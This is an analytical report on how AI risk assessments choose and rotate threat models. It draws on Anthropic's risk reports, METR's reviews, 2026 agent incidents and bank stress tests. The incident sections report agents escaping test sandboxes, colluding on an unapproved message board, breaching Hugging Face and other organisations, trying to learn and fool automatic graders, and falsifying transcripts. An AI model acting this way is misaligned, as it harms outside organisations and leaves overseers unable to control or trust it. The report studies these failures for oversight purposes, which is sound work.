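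Those increases are harder to interpret. Between February and August, Anthropic changed the models it examined (from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2"), the structure of the misalignment argument, and the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. A reader who sees "very low" become "low" can't easily tell whether the models became more dangerous or the analysis became more careful. Keeping the same four threat models made the comparison possible, but Anthropic would also have had to apply the February method to the August models to tell these explanations apart.

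### Eleven months without a filter

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presents a gap in biological weapons safeguards as the most serious disclosure in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block requests for help with such weapons did not run on chats with contractors. Anthropic had not noticed, and it revised its February view of the risk once it found out.

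This is a good argument for covering more than the core threat. Anthropic would have had no reason to discuss the filters in a report on sabotage alone, like the pilot. Most of the press coverage of the August report was about the misalignment rating. Anthropic could have disclosed the gap some other way, but having to write a section on chemical and biological weapons every few months makes it more likely that somebody asks about the filters.

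It also shows that a report can cover a threat at length and still miss a gap in the safeguards. The February report had a 17-page section on this threat. In it, Anthropic described real-time classifiers as a main safeguard and rated the risk very low while part of its traffic was bypassing them. An assessor who reads a description of the classifiers learns only what the company believes about them, so finding the gap required checking each system to see whether they were switched on. In this case, confirming that every product ran a classifier would have been far more useful than spending the same hours writing another ten pages on how attackers evade them.

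The disclosure probably helped Anthropic's credibility with at least one regular critic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had been wrong to doubt periodic reports, because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. He added that this assumes Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst. Outside review is supposed to test that assumption, but METR's five reviews of Anthropic's reports all deal with sabotage, misalignment or automated research, and none covers the chemical and biological sections, where the gap was.

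### METR's first look at automated research

METR's staff could see much more in some reviews than in others. For the February reports, Anthropic gave METR the documents and some non-public material, and METR judged whether the arguments were sound. METR (2026) published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March. Anthropic had already sent METR a revised version of the report, and METR expected similar changes to the public version.

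In May METR (2026) reviewed the five-page section on automated research, in which Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the evidence in the report did not establish it, and on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed. It was reassured by other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

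Many of the problems came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", which can matter in a small sample. METR recommended a larger survey with more precise options, along with other evidence that would show progress earlier.

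The most important objection was about the threat model. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI might substantially speed up research well before that point, which could contribute to the same danger. A reviewer who knows the subject can spot this kind of gap without special access, because it is in the reasoning. METR could not determine from the report how large the acceleration was.

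### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two sections of the August report very differently. For the section on misalignment, three METR staff read the internal version and published their comments on October 20. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part but did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing the company's feedback. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi's heading for the episode was that METR questions the methodology but affirms that risk is low.

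METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, draws on a much larger investigation. That investigation lasted about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's August report had said the company did not believe its models had reached that threshold. KSL reports that METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

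Both reviews ended at "low", but the extra weeks made a difference to the warning. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time it reaches the threshold. If it misjudges whether it has reached the threshold, those measures could come late, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

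Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models with METR, along with years of data on how efficiently it trains models, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and data on how much code was written and how much money was spent on running agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration met often with METR's team and collected data for it. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

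The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also includes models it has not released. For the central measurement, METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. Since then, it has grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

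Taking the interviews and other evidence into account as well, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the statistical interval, which seems right because the index has problems that the interval doesn't account for. Chan and Huamani report two of them in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The speed-up may exist only for well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer or language model can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper. METR's staff also did not fully agree with each other.

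The acceleration is harder to explain than to measure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted, and that METR's best guess is that about 80% of today's speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so outsiders should be less confident in it than in the 1.9 figure.

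Even if these figures are right, it is a close question whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra, AI alone would bring it to about 1.8 times the old pace, slightly under the threshold. At three times the old pace, the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6, well over the threshold. The baselines also differ, since Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in 2018–2024 and METR's estimate starts from March 2024. Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while METR's formal wording for the July models was "plausible". Both readings seem reasonable given how uncertain the numbers are.

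One result supports METR's complaint in May about surveys. The Indian Express reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. The company's measured progress was only about twice as fast. People can be much faster at particular tasks without the whole organisation speeding up as much, for instance if they still have to wait for experiments to finish. But an assessor who had only the survey could not have worked out how much faster the company was progressing.

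METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months. It added that its understanding of the bottlenecks "changed several times" as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in the current version. This is probably the clearest sign in the record that depth matters, because a team that stopped after three weeks might have published one of the earlier versions.

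### Was it the depth?

The October and November reviews are hard to compare because METR had much more access for the second one but was also studying a different subject. Acceleration leaves traces that a company already records, such as test scores and computing budgets, whereas misalignment that a model hides may leave very few. Eleven weeks spent studying misalignment inside Anthropic might have produced an equally striking finding, or mostly ambiguous transcripts.

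METR's May and November reviews make a better comparison because the company, reviewer and threat model are the same. In May, METR could say that Anthropic's argument ignored partial acceleration, and by November it could quantify that acceleration. The models had changed in between, so some of the difference reflects new facts rather than closer inspection. METR also had experience from the first review, and its second team could start from the first team's objections. People claim this advantage for a fixed design, but this is the only case in the record that shows it, and the extra access probably contributed more than the experience.

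The deep investigation arguably told people less than the headlines suggested. thezvi had expected roughly this result from public information. He points out that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. By his account, the result surprised other people, including METR's own team, who had not expected substantial acceleration.

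The unreleased models seem to have mattered. thezvi says that with public models alone one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, but that this argument fails once the internal models are added to the chart. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models for the same kinds of ability and published two weeks later, but no outsider can run such tests on a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. On this question, access to a few scores was probably more useful than many extra weeks of outside testing.

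Deep access also made the findings more current. METR published its light review of the misalignment section 97 days after the July 15 cut-off for evidence, and its deep review of the automated-research section 113 days after. By November Anthropic had trained two more models, and reviews published that late mostly describe the past. But because METR had access inside the company until late October, it could also report on conditions that month, which nobody could have worked out from the August report.

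Anthropic's redactions removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages, which limited what readers could check. Under the transparency terms in its October 2026 statement on its approach to risk assessment, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason, and it would apply to almost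 any deep study of this threat.

### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic has since given evaluators more lasting access. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers "employee-level access". It calls this embedded evaluation and compares it to regulators placing examiners inside banks. McCandlish says the acceleration study began well before this and is separate. Jurkovic and colleagues did not have this access for their October review and expect future work to have different terms.

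Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security firms. The most critical came from Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who argued that a six-person team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own tests, and that something would go unreviewed. He said he has seen auditors of large systems find real problems wherever they had time to look, with the rest amounting to "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Others in the article were much more positive. These are quick comments from people who sell security services, and none of them had seen the evaluators at work.

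Still, Krell's arithmetic is about right. If six people split up across the four threat models in Anthropic's reports, each threat model gets one or two people, and nobody will repeat the acceleration study at the same depth. If all six stay on loss of control, the chemical and biological safeguards, which failed unnoticed for eleven months, will continue to have no outside reviewer working within the company. The team has to choose between depth and coverage even with employee-level access, but that access makes switching easier, because a team already inside can follow up a new problem without first negotiating for data.

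One case suggests that an outside review can also improve an assessment before the reviewers start, because the company has to prepare material for them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material to share with METR, its staff discovered a further set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. METR had not noticed that this set was missing. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

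### One threat at four companies

In an exercise in early 2026, METR studied one threat model, rogue deployment, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's reports, by contrast, looked at four threat models in one company. In Anthropic's February report, rogue deployment is one of eight routes within one of four sections.

The subject follows from METR's plan, announced in late 2025, to assess the near-term risk of loss of control across the industry. A common threat model suits that goal because it would show, for example, if one company watches its agents closely and another barely does. Reports from four companies are very hard to compare when each uses its own list of threats and its own methods. However, a finding about rogue deployment provides almost no evidence about whether any of the four could stop a customer from getting help with a pathogen.

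These assessments were meant to be periodic. A limited search found no second round at any of the four companies, so there is no evidence yet on whether repeating the same threat model would have improved the analysis, or whether the companies would have prepared for it.

METR assessed rogue deployment at four companies in early 2026, and by the autumn had moved to a deep study of research acceleration at one of them, with a light review of misalignment. This is the closest AI assessment has come to a rotating design, although METR doesn't call it a rotation and access seems to have decided the order at least as much as any plan. As one would expect with rotation, the results on one threat model aged while METR studied another. The acceleration work was timely, but the four-company comparison on rogue deployment dates from before Anthropic trained Models 2, 3 and 4.

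### Shanghai AI Laboratory's shorter list

Shanghai AI Laboratory narrowed its list of risks between editions, whereas Anthropic had widened its own. In July 2025 it tested models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The February 2026 edition dropped biological and chemical risks, as well as collusion, and covered the other five.

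The lab assessed the remaining areas in more detail, adding more complex cyberattack scenarios and a self-replication test in which the agent has limited resources. It tested whether models could persuade other models and examined how agents can go wrong as they build up their own memory and tools. It also tested ways to reduce the risks it had measured, which may be the most useful addition because a developer can act on a mitigation more easily than on a score.

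That is what one would hope to get from covering fewer threats. But it is odd that the next edition dropped biological and chemical risk, because of the seven areas, that was the one the lab had said most plainly in 2025 needed a deeper assessment.

The summary of the 2026 edition does not explain the change. The reason may be innocent, since good biological tests need specialists and sometimes a laboratory, the results can be too sensitive to publish, and the lab may have continued the work elsewhere. But a reader with only the two editions can't tell whether the lab now considers the risk smaller, found it too hard to measure, or ran out of time.

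## AI incidents of 2026 compared with the threat models already assessed

In 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, in most of the known cases while developers were testing the agents. Assessors can compare these incidents with the threat models they had already studied. If those threat models covered what happened, the list of threat models was adequate and something else went wrong. If not, assessors need a longer list or a better way of choosing what goes on it.

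### What happened

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents gained unauthorised access to the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13. They obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

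Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

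Hugging Face noticed first and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, when agents were still widening their access inside the company, and staff made the connection on July 20.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27 an alert led responders to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 a shared software service failed under the agents' traffic. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on July 7, one day before the agents got out again.

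Anthropic disclosed its own case on July 30. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that Anthropic believed were sealed, and then entered the systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that there were three victims and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic found these cases by searching old transcripts, so the earliest went unrecognised for up to about three months.

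In the remaining case, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public Medicare files in Australia. How to classify the incident depends on its date, its scale, how it was discovered and what task the agent was doing. Without those facts, it can't count as evidence for or against any way of choosing threat models.

The harm from the two better-documented incidents was real but far below even the lower of OpenAI's two severity thresholds.

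### Had anyone assessed these threats?

A threat model counts as "named and analysed" if assessors had listed it and published evidence about it before the incident. It is "named but not analysed" if it appeared on a list with little published work about it, and "absent" if it did not appear at all. Two comparisons are relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, because METR had also assessed OpenAI from outside.

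| Incident | Earlier document | Classification | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework | Named but not analysed (doubtful) | Both cover cyber, and the newer one covers loss of control, mostly with exploratory tiers. OpenAI may have done analysis it did not publish. |
| Hugging Face | METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Named and analysed (doubtful) | METR studied rogue deployment at OpenAI, but OpenAI had started these agents itself. |
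| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic's Risk Report, February 2026 | Named and analysed (doubtful) | Anthropic wrote 45 pages on sabotage, but the breaches may owe more to a configuration mistake. |
| Medicare files | OpenAI's two frameworks | Unclassified | The answer depends on whether the agent was in a test, working for a customer or acting beyond its instructions. |

METR came closest to predicting the attack. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk of rogue deployment at four companies from February 16 to March 16. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. It had also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some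 of those agents had broken out of test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

That was a good warning, published about two months ahead, but it doesn't match the incident exactly. A rogue deployment is one that nobody at the company knows about or has approved, whereas OpenAI knew these agents were running but not what they were doing. The finding was also out of date. OpenAI writes that the internal research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents were misusing the shared service, which began in May. METR therefore could not have tested the finished model in March.

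OpenAI already listed cybersecurity among the risks it tracked, and the test that went wrong was a cybersecurity test. But ExploitGym measured what a model could do when asked to hack something, while the attack depended on what models would do without being asked. OpenAI did not build a test of how readily its models compromise systems outside the task until after the attack.

Anthropic's case is the hardest to classify. In its February report, the company considered models copying themselves out of its systems and rogue deployments inside the company, both of which involve a model pursuing its own ends. If a model attacks a real business because a badly configured test made that business look like a target, the cause is closer to an industrial accident. The usual lists divide threats into misuse by people and misalignment of models, and such an accident fits neither category well.

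No incident in the table is labelled "absent", partly because the categories are so wide. Almost anything an agent does without permission can count as loss of control once it has happened. The assessors' coverage looks worse when judged by specific scenarios. None of the frameworks discussed earlier describes hundreds of agents from separate tests joining forces against an outside company. Shanghai AI Laboratory had dropped its tests for collusion between agents five months before the attack.

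The classification also hides that in all of these cases assessors knew about the threat but had not looked for it where it appeared. OpenAI says it had monitored models' written reasoning mainly in agents that staff used for coding, and less in training runs and tests. Anthropic's breaches also began in tests. The gap in its biological-weapons filters was on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the February report had not considered those platforms a source of risk.

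This pattern rests on very few cases, and they are not a fair sample. Hugging Face could notice intruders and chose to go public. Someone who got useful help with a pathogen would not announce it, and people who changed their minds because of an AI system's messages might never know that was the cause. The record of 2026 therefore leans towards break-ins and is little help in deciding how much attention biological weapons or manipulation deserve.

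Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. The outside reviewers looked almost entirely at the week of July 7 to 13, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response. In September, TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* relayed a Reuters report that investigators had found unauthorised agent messages on more than ten websites that nobody had previously disclosed. A fuller record could change the classifications.

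### What each design might have caught

The success of a fixed design would have depended on which worst case the assessors had picked. A team that studied biological weapons every cycle would have missed both incidents, while one that studied loss of control would have been looking in roughly the right area, as METR was.

The frequency of assessments would have mattered too. If METR had repeated its exercise every three months, the second round would have run from mid-May to mid-June, when OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages. Evaluators who asked staff about recent misbehaviour might have learned what the internal team saw in late May. The importance of that information is easier to see in hindsight, though. OpenAI had the same information, and its incident-response leaders still did not recognise the significance of the message board in early July.

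With a rotating design, catching the problem would have depended mostly on luck. If the team took five threat models in random order, the chance that loss of control came up that quarter was one in five. Counting cyberattack as well raises the chance to two in five, but a team studying cyberattack might have spent the quarter on what criminals could do with the model after release.

A broad design has one advantage here, because the attack on Hugging Face involved two threat models. OpenAI lost control of its agents while measuring a cyber capability. Analysts covering both threat models might have asked what a model good enough to pass a hacking test could do to the computers running the test. But with three analyst-months per threat model, they might also have read that the environment was isolated and accepted it without investigating further, much as Anthropic did with its biological-weapons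 filters in February.

Core-plus-rotation would have worked if loss of control was the core and if the analysts had looked beyond the agents that staff use every day. METR's work at Anthropic shows why the second condition matters. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks of attacking the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* page. This was a deep study of the relevant threat at the relevant company, but it covered only a subset of those systems, and it is unclear whether the subset included the test environments. The earliest of the misconfigured tests dates from the following month.

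Teams could therefore keep the same threat model and rotate the places they inspect. One cycle might cover agents used by staff, the next training runs and tests, and a third contractors' tools. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the argument for it rests on incidents that are already known. It would at least take less work than learning a new subject each time, since analysts could reuse most of what they know about how agents misbehave.

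Assessing a single model at release would have helped little. On June 26, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved. OpenAI says agents in a test run first took administrator-level control of the shared service the same day. An evaluator assessing the model had no particular reason to examine that service.

### Small failures and the worst case

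One objection to studying the most severe outcome is that it draws attention away from ordinary failures, such as a broken test or an alert that nobody follows up. The attack on Hugging Face involved many such failures. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers them a major reason models started probing their surroundings. Removing the broken tasks from the test might have prevented much of the trouble.

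This doesn't show that worry about catastrophe caused the neglect. The staff who let the June run continue were handling a security alert, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that focusing on extreme scenarios distracted them. OpenAI's severity thresholds may have had some effect, since a framework for preventing thousands of deaths gives staff no reason to investigate agents leaving notes for each other, but this is a guess about motives.

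METR collected 44 mostly small incidents at four companies because it was studying a severe threat model. Every case of an agent faking results or leaving its test environment is useful for judging whether agents could start a rogue deployment, but such cases are much less useful to a team asked only to estimate how bad a takeover would be.

Defenders of the worst-case approach reply that these failures are early stages of the severe outcome. The sequence of events at OpenAI gives this some support. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet on May 8, others had succeeded by May 26, agents had administrator-level control of a shared service by the end of June, and hundreds attacked another company in July. OpenAI also found that the model probed off-limits infrastructure increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the main model, because it sometimes earned rewards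 for doing so. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

OpenAI is less alarmed by the episode, which it calls an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents all at once. It also found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the same test used the instructions and software from its commercial products. That is encouraging for customers, but developers will keep testing models with safeguards off to find out what the models can do. METR's 44 earlier incidents and the breaches at Anthropic also make it hard to regard the episode as an outlier.

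Still, this attack was far from a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI says they were looking for answers online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects what to study next. Better-protected answer keys would remove much of the motive if the agents were after answers, but if they were learning to deceive whatever judged them, the same behavior could carry over to the monitors that companies rely on for safety.

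The evidence on deception is mixed. The outside team found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. OpenAI saw little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than automatic graders. The early-stage argument therefore holds for some parts of the severe outcome: unauthorised access, coordination and concealment from software. There is no evidence here that the agents had a lasting aim of their own, which the worst versions of the threat model generally require.

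### What changed afterwards

OpenAI widened the scope of its own checks. It extended the monitoring of models' reasoning to training runs and tests of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It also committed to measuring misalignment in experimental models that it never plans to release, and is expanding its tests of how agents behave when they meet other agents. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company tuned the monitoring knowing what to look for.

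Anthropic's August report has sections on monitoring and on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed-off environment) during training and evaluations. These sections may not be a response to the company's breaches, because the report's evidence cut-off was July 15, two weeks before the company disclosed them. Anthropic admitted in its review of the filter gap that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems exist. An assessor can respond to such an admission by setting aside time to look for problems nobody has named.

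Among outside evaluators, the clearest shift is towards monitoring. In October METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood researcher had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for catching misaligned agents and had found several new weaknesses. The exercise repeated one from March at a different company. Also in October, METR proposed a method for assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. So METR still wants to study worst cases after the incidents, and if anything it now wants much closer access to do so.

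OpenAI has accepted only part of that. In November it announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but said in a footnote that METR's would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on several grounds and choose which staff Apollo interviews, and that Transluce sees only what OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the announcements. The four evaluators' results will also be hard to compare because each works under different terms.

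### Using incident logs to choose threat models

In July METR proposed that AI companies log every incident in which an agent seriously misbehaves and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would first establish what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned fix would address it.

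One of METR's questions is especially useful here, namely whether the agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances. To answer it, investigators could rebuild the situation, raise the stakes and see where the model stops. This would use a small incident to test a catastrophic threat model, so assessors wouldn't have to choose between studying the two.

METR designed the proposal to explain incidents, but a fairly simple extension would be to use the log to decide what to assess next. Suppose a company's log for one quarter has thirty cases of agents cheating on tests, eight of agents using passwords nobody gave them, and two of agents altering records. If the quarter before had two password cases and no altered records, the next cycle should probably examine password use and record tampering, even though cheating is far more common. A team could keep loss of control as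 its core threat model and use the log to choose the others.

Such a log would need much more detail than public ones offer. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents drawn from news coverage. Its entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) combines the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in one short, AI-generated summary. Readers can learn from it that something happened, but not whether a test was misconfigured or a model broke out of a sound one.

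Investigations also take a lot of time and money. METR expects a full one to take weeks or months. The three researchers at OpenAI spent around $400,000 in computing credits and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that these AI analysts' main fault was being "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. A company with dozens of incidents a quarter could investigate only a few this way, so someone would still have to decide which ones looked most serious.

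The larger weakness is that companies decide what to report. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI go further and propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI did so with the company's consent.

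Even a complete log would contain only incidents that had already happened and that somebody had noticed. Such a log would have drawn assessors' attention to OpenAI's test environments by June. They would have found no entry for a novel biological weapon, but could not have taken that as evidence that the threat was small.

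## What bank stress tests and financial audits show about repeating and varying scenarios

Bank supervisors have repeated large risk assessments since 2009, so they have a much longer record than anyone assessing AI. In a stress test, a supervisor imagines a severe but plausible crisis, such as a recession with 10% unemployment and a collapse in house prices. It then uses data on each bank's loans and investments to project what the bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. If the projected capital is too low, the bank has to hold more.

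Financial auditors have a similar problem, because they return to the same company every year and can't test everything. They have written rules about what they may leave until the next audit.

Bank stress tests and financial audits offer a history of supervisors revising their approach, a few studies of repeated tests, and rules that practitioners have settled on. Neither profession seems to have run a controlled comparison of fixed, rotating and broad designs.

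### The same recession every year

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, ran its first stress test with the Treasury in early 2009, when investors no longer trusted what banks said about their mortgage losses. Michael Barr, who was then at the Treasury and is now a Fed governor, writes in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that supervisors tested 19 institutions against one severe scenario and found 10 of them a combined $75 billion short of capital. Nine of the 10 raised the money from private investors within six months.

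One scenario was enough because investors were all worried about losses on housing. It also helped that the government was ready to put capital into banks that could not raise it, which Barr says played a big role. The 2009 test is therefore good evidence for using a single worst case in an emergency when everyone agrees what the emergency is, but AI assessors have no such agreement.

Congress made the stress test annual in 2010. The Fed wrote three scenarios each year: a baseline close to what forecasters expected, an adverse one, and a severely adverse one modelled on US recessions since the Second World War. In the terms used for AI, the deep recession is the threat model, which the Fed kept while changing the scenario within it each year.

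Some of the changes were substantial. According to the Fed's policy statement (Federal Register, 2019), recent scenarios had included oil-price shocks, a severe recession in the euro area and a hard landing in China, depending on banks' exposures and the state of the economy. But the core of the severely adverse scenario followed published formulas. Unemployment would typically rise by about four percentage points, and in most cases to at least 10%. From April 2019, house prices relative to incomes would fall by a quarter or to their lowest point in the Great Recession, whichever was the bigger drop.

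These formulas make the scenario harsher when the economy is doing well. To reach 10%, unemployment has to rise 5.5 points if it starts at 4.5%, but only 3 points if it starts at 7%. The Fed wants this because banks tend to take more risk in good times. It also means that results from different years are not directly comparable, even though the threat model is the same.

*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks' total capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any since the Fed reformed the system in 2020. The banks may have become safer or prepared better, or the scenario or the models may have become milder. Readers of Anthropic's two Risk Reports had the same difficulty telling why the ratings rose between February and August.

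A 2018 law reduced the number of scenarios the Fed must run from three to two, and the Fed later dropped the adverse scenario. The law also let the Fed test smaller banks less often. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets now need only "periodic" tests, generally every other year. The Fed therefore spends more of its effort on the banks whose failure would do the most damage, but it uses one threat model for every bank it tests.

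The 2019 policy statement also records that the Fed considered adding a shock to "wholesale" funding, the short-term money that banks borrow from other institutions and can lose in a crisis. Several commenters supported the idea, and one wanted the scenario to include a run on part of the banks' funding. The Fed acknowledged that this was a key risk the test did not address, but postponed the change until it had done more research on how to measure the risk. OpenAI follows much the same reasoning when it keeps AI threats in research categories until better tests exist.

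### Barr's case for several scenarios

Three large US banks failed in the spring of 2023, without a severe recession. Depositors withdrew their money after rising interest rates had reduced the value of the banks' bonds. In the Fed's usual stress test scenario, by contrast, unemployment rises sharply and interest rates fall. That October, Barr (2023) argued in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* that one scenario cannot cover the plausible risks to all large banks.

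None of the three banks that failed in 2023 had taken the Fed's stress test, which makes their failures weaker evidence against it. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was not due to take its first until 2024. The failures do show that a kind of crisis the Fed wasn't simulating can happen, and that a bank prepared for a deep recession could still be badly exposed to rising rates.

Barr gave two other reasons for adding scenarios. First, the Fed's models are based mostly on past data, so they may do badly when the economy changes in new ways. Second, if the test covers the same risks every year, banks may invest less in their own risk management and crowd into assets that the test treats as low-risk. The whole banking system then becomes exposed to the risks the test leaves out.

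Barr did not want to replace the recession scenario, though. Since 2020 the Fed has used its result to set each bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital the bank must hold. The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the simulated crisis plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. For example, if a bank's capital falls from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9% at the worst point, and it plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. A bank cannot plan its lending if its buffer swings because the Fed has switched from a recession to an inflation shock, so Barr accepted that this part of the test should be fairly predictable.

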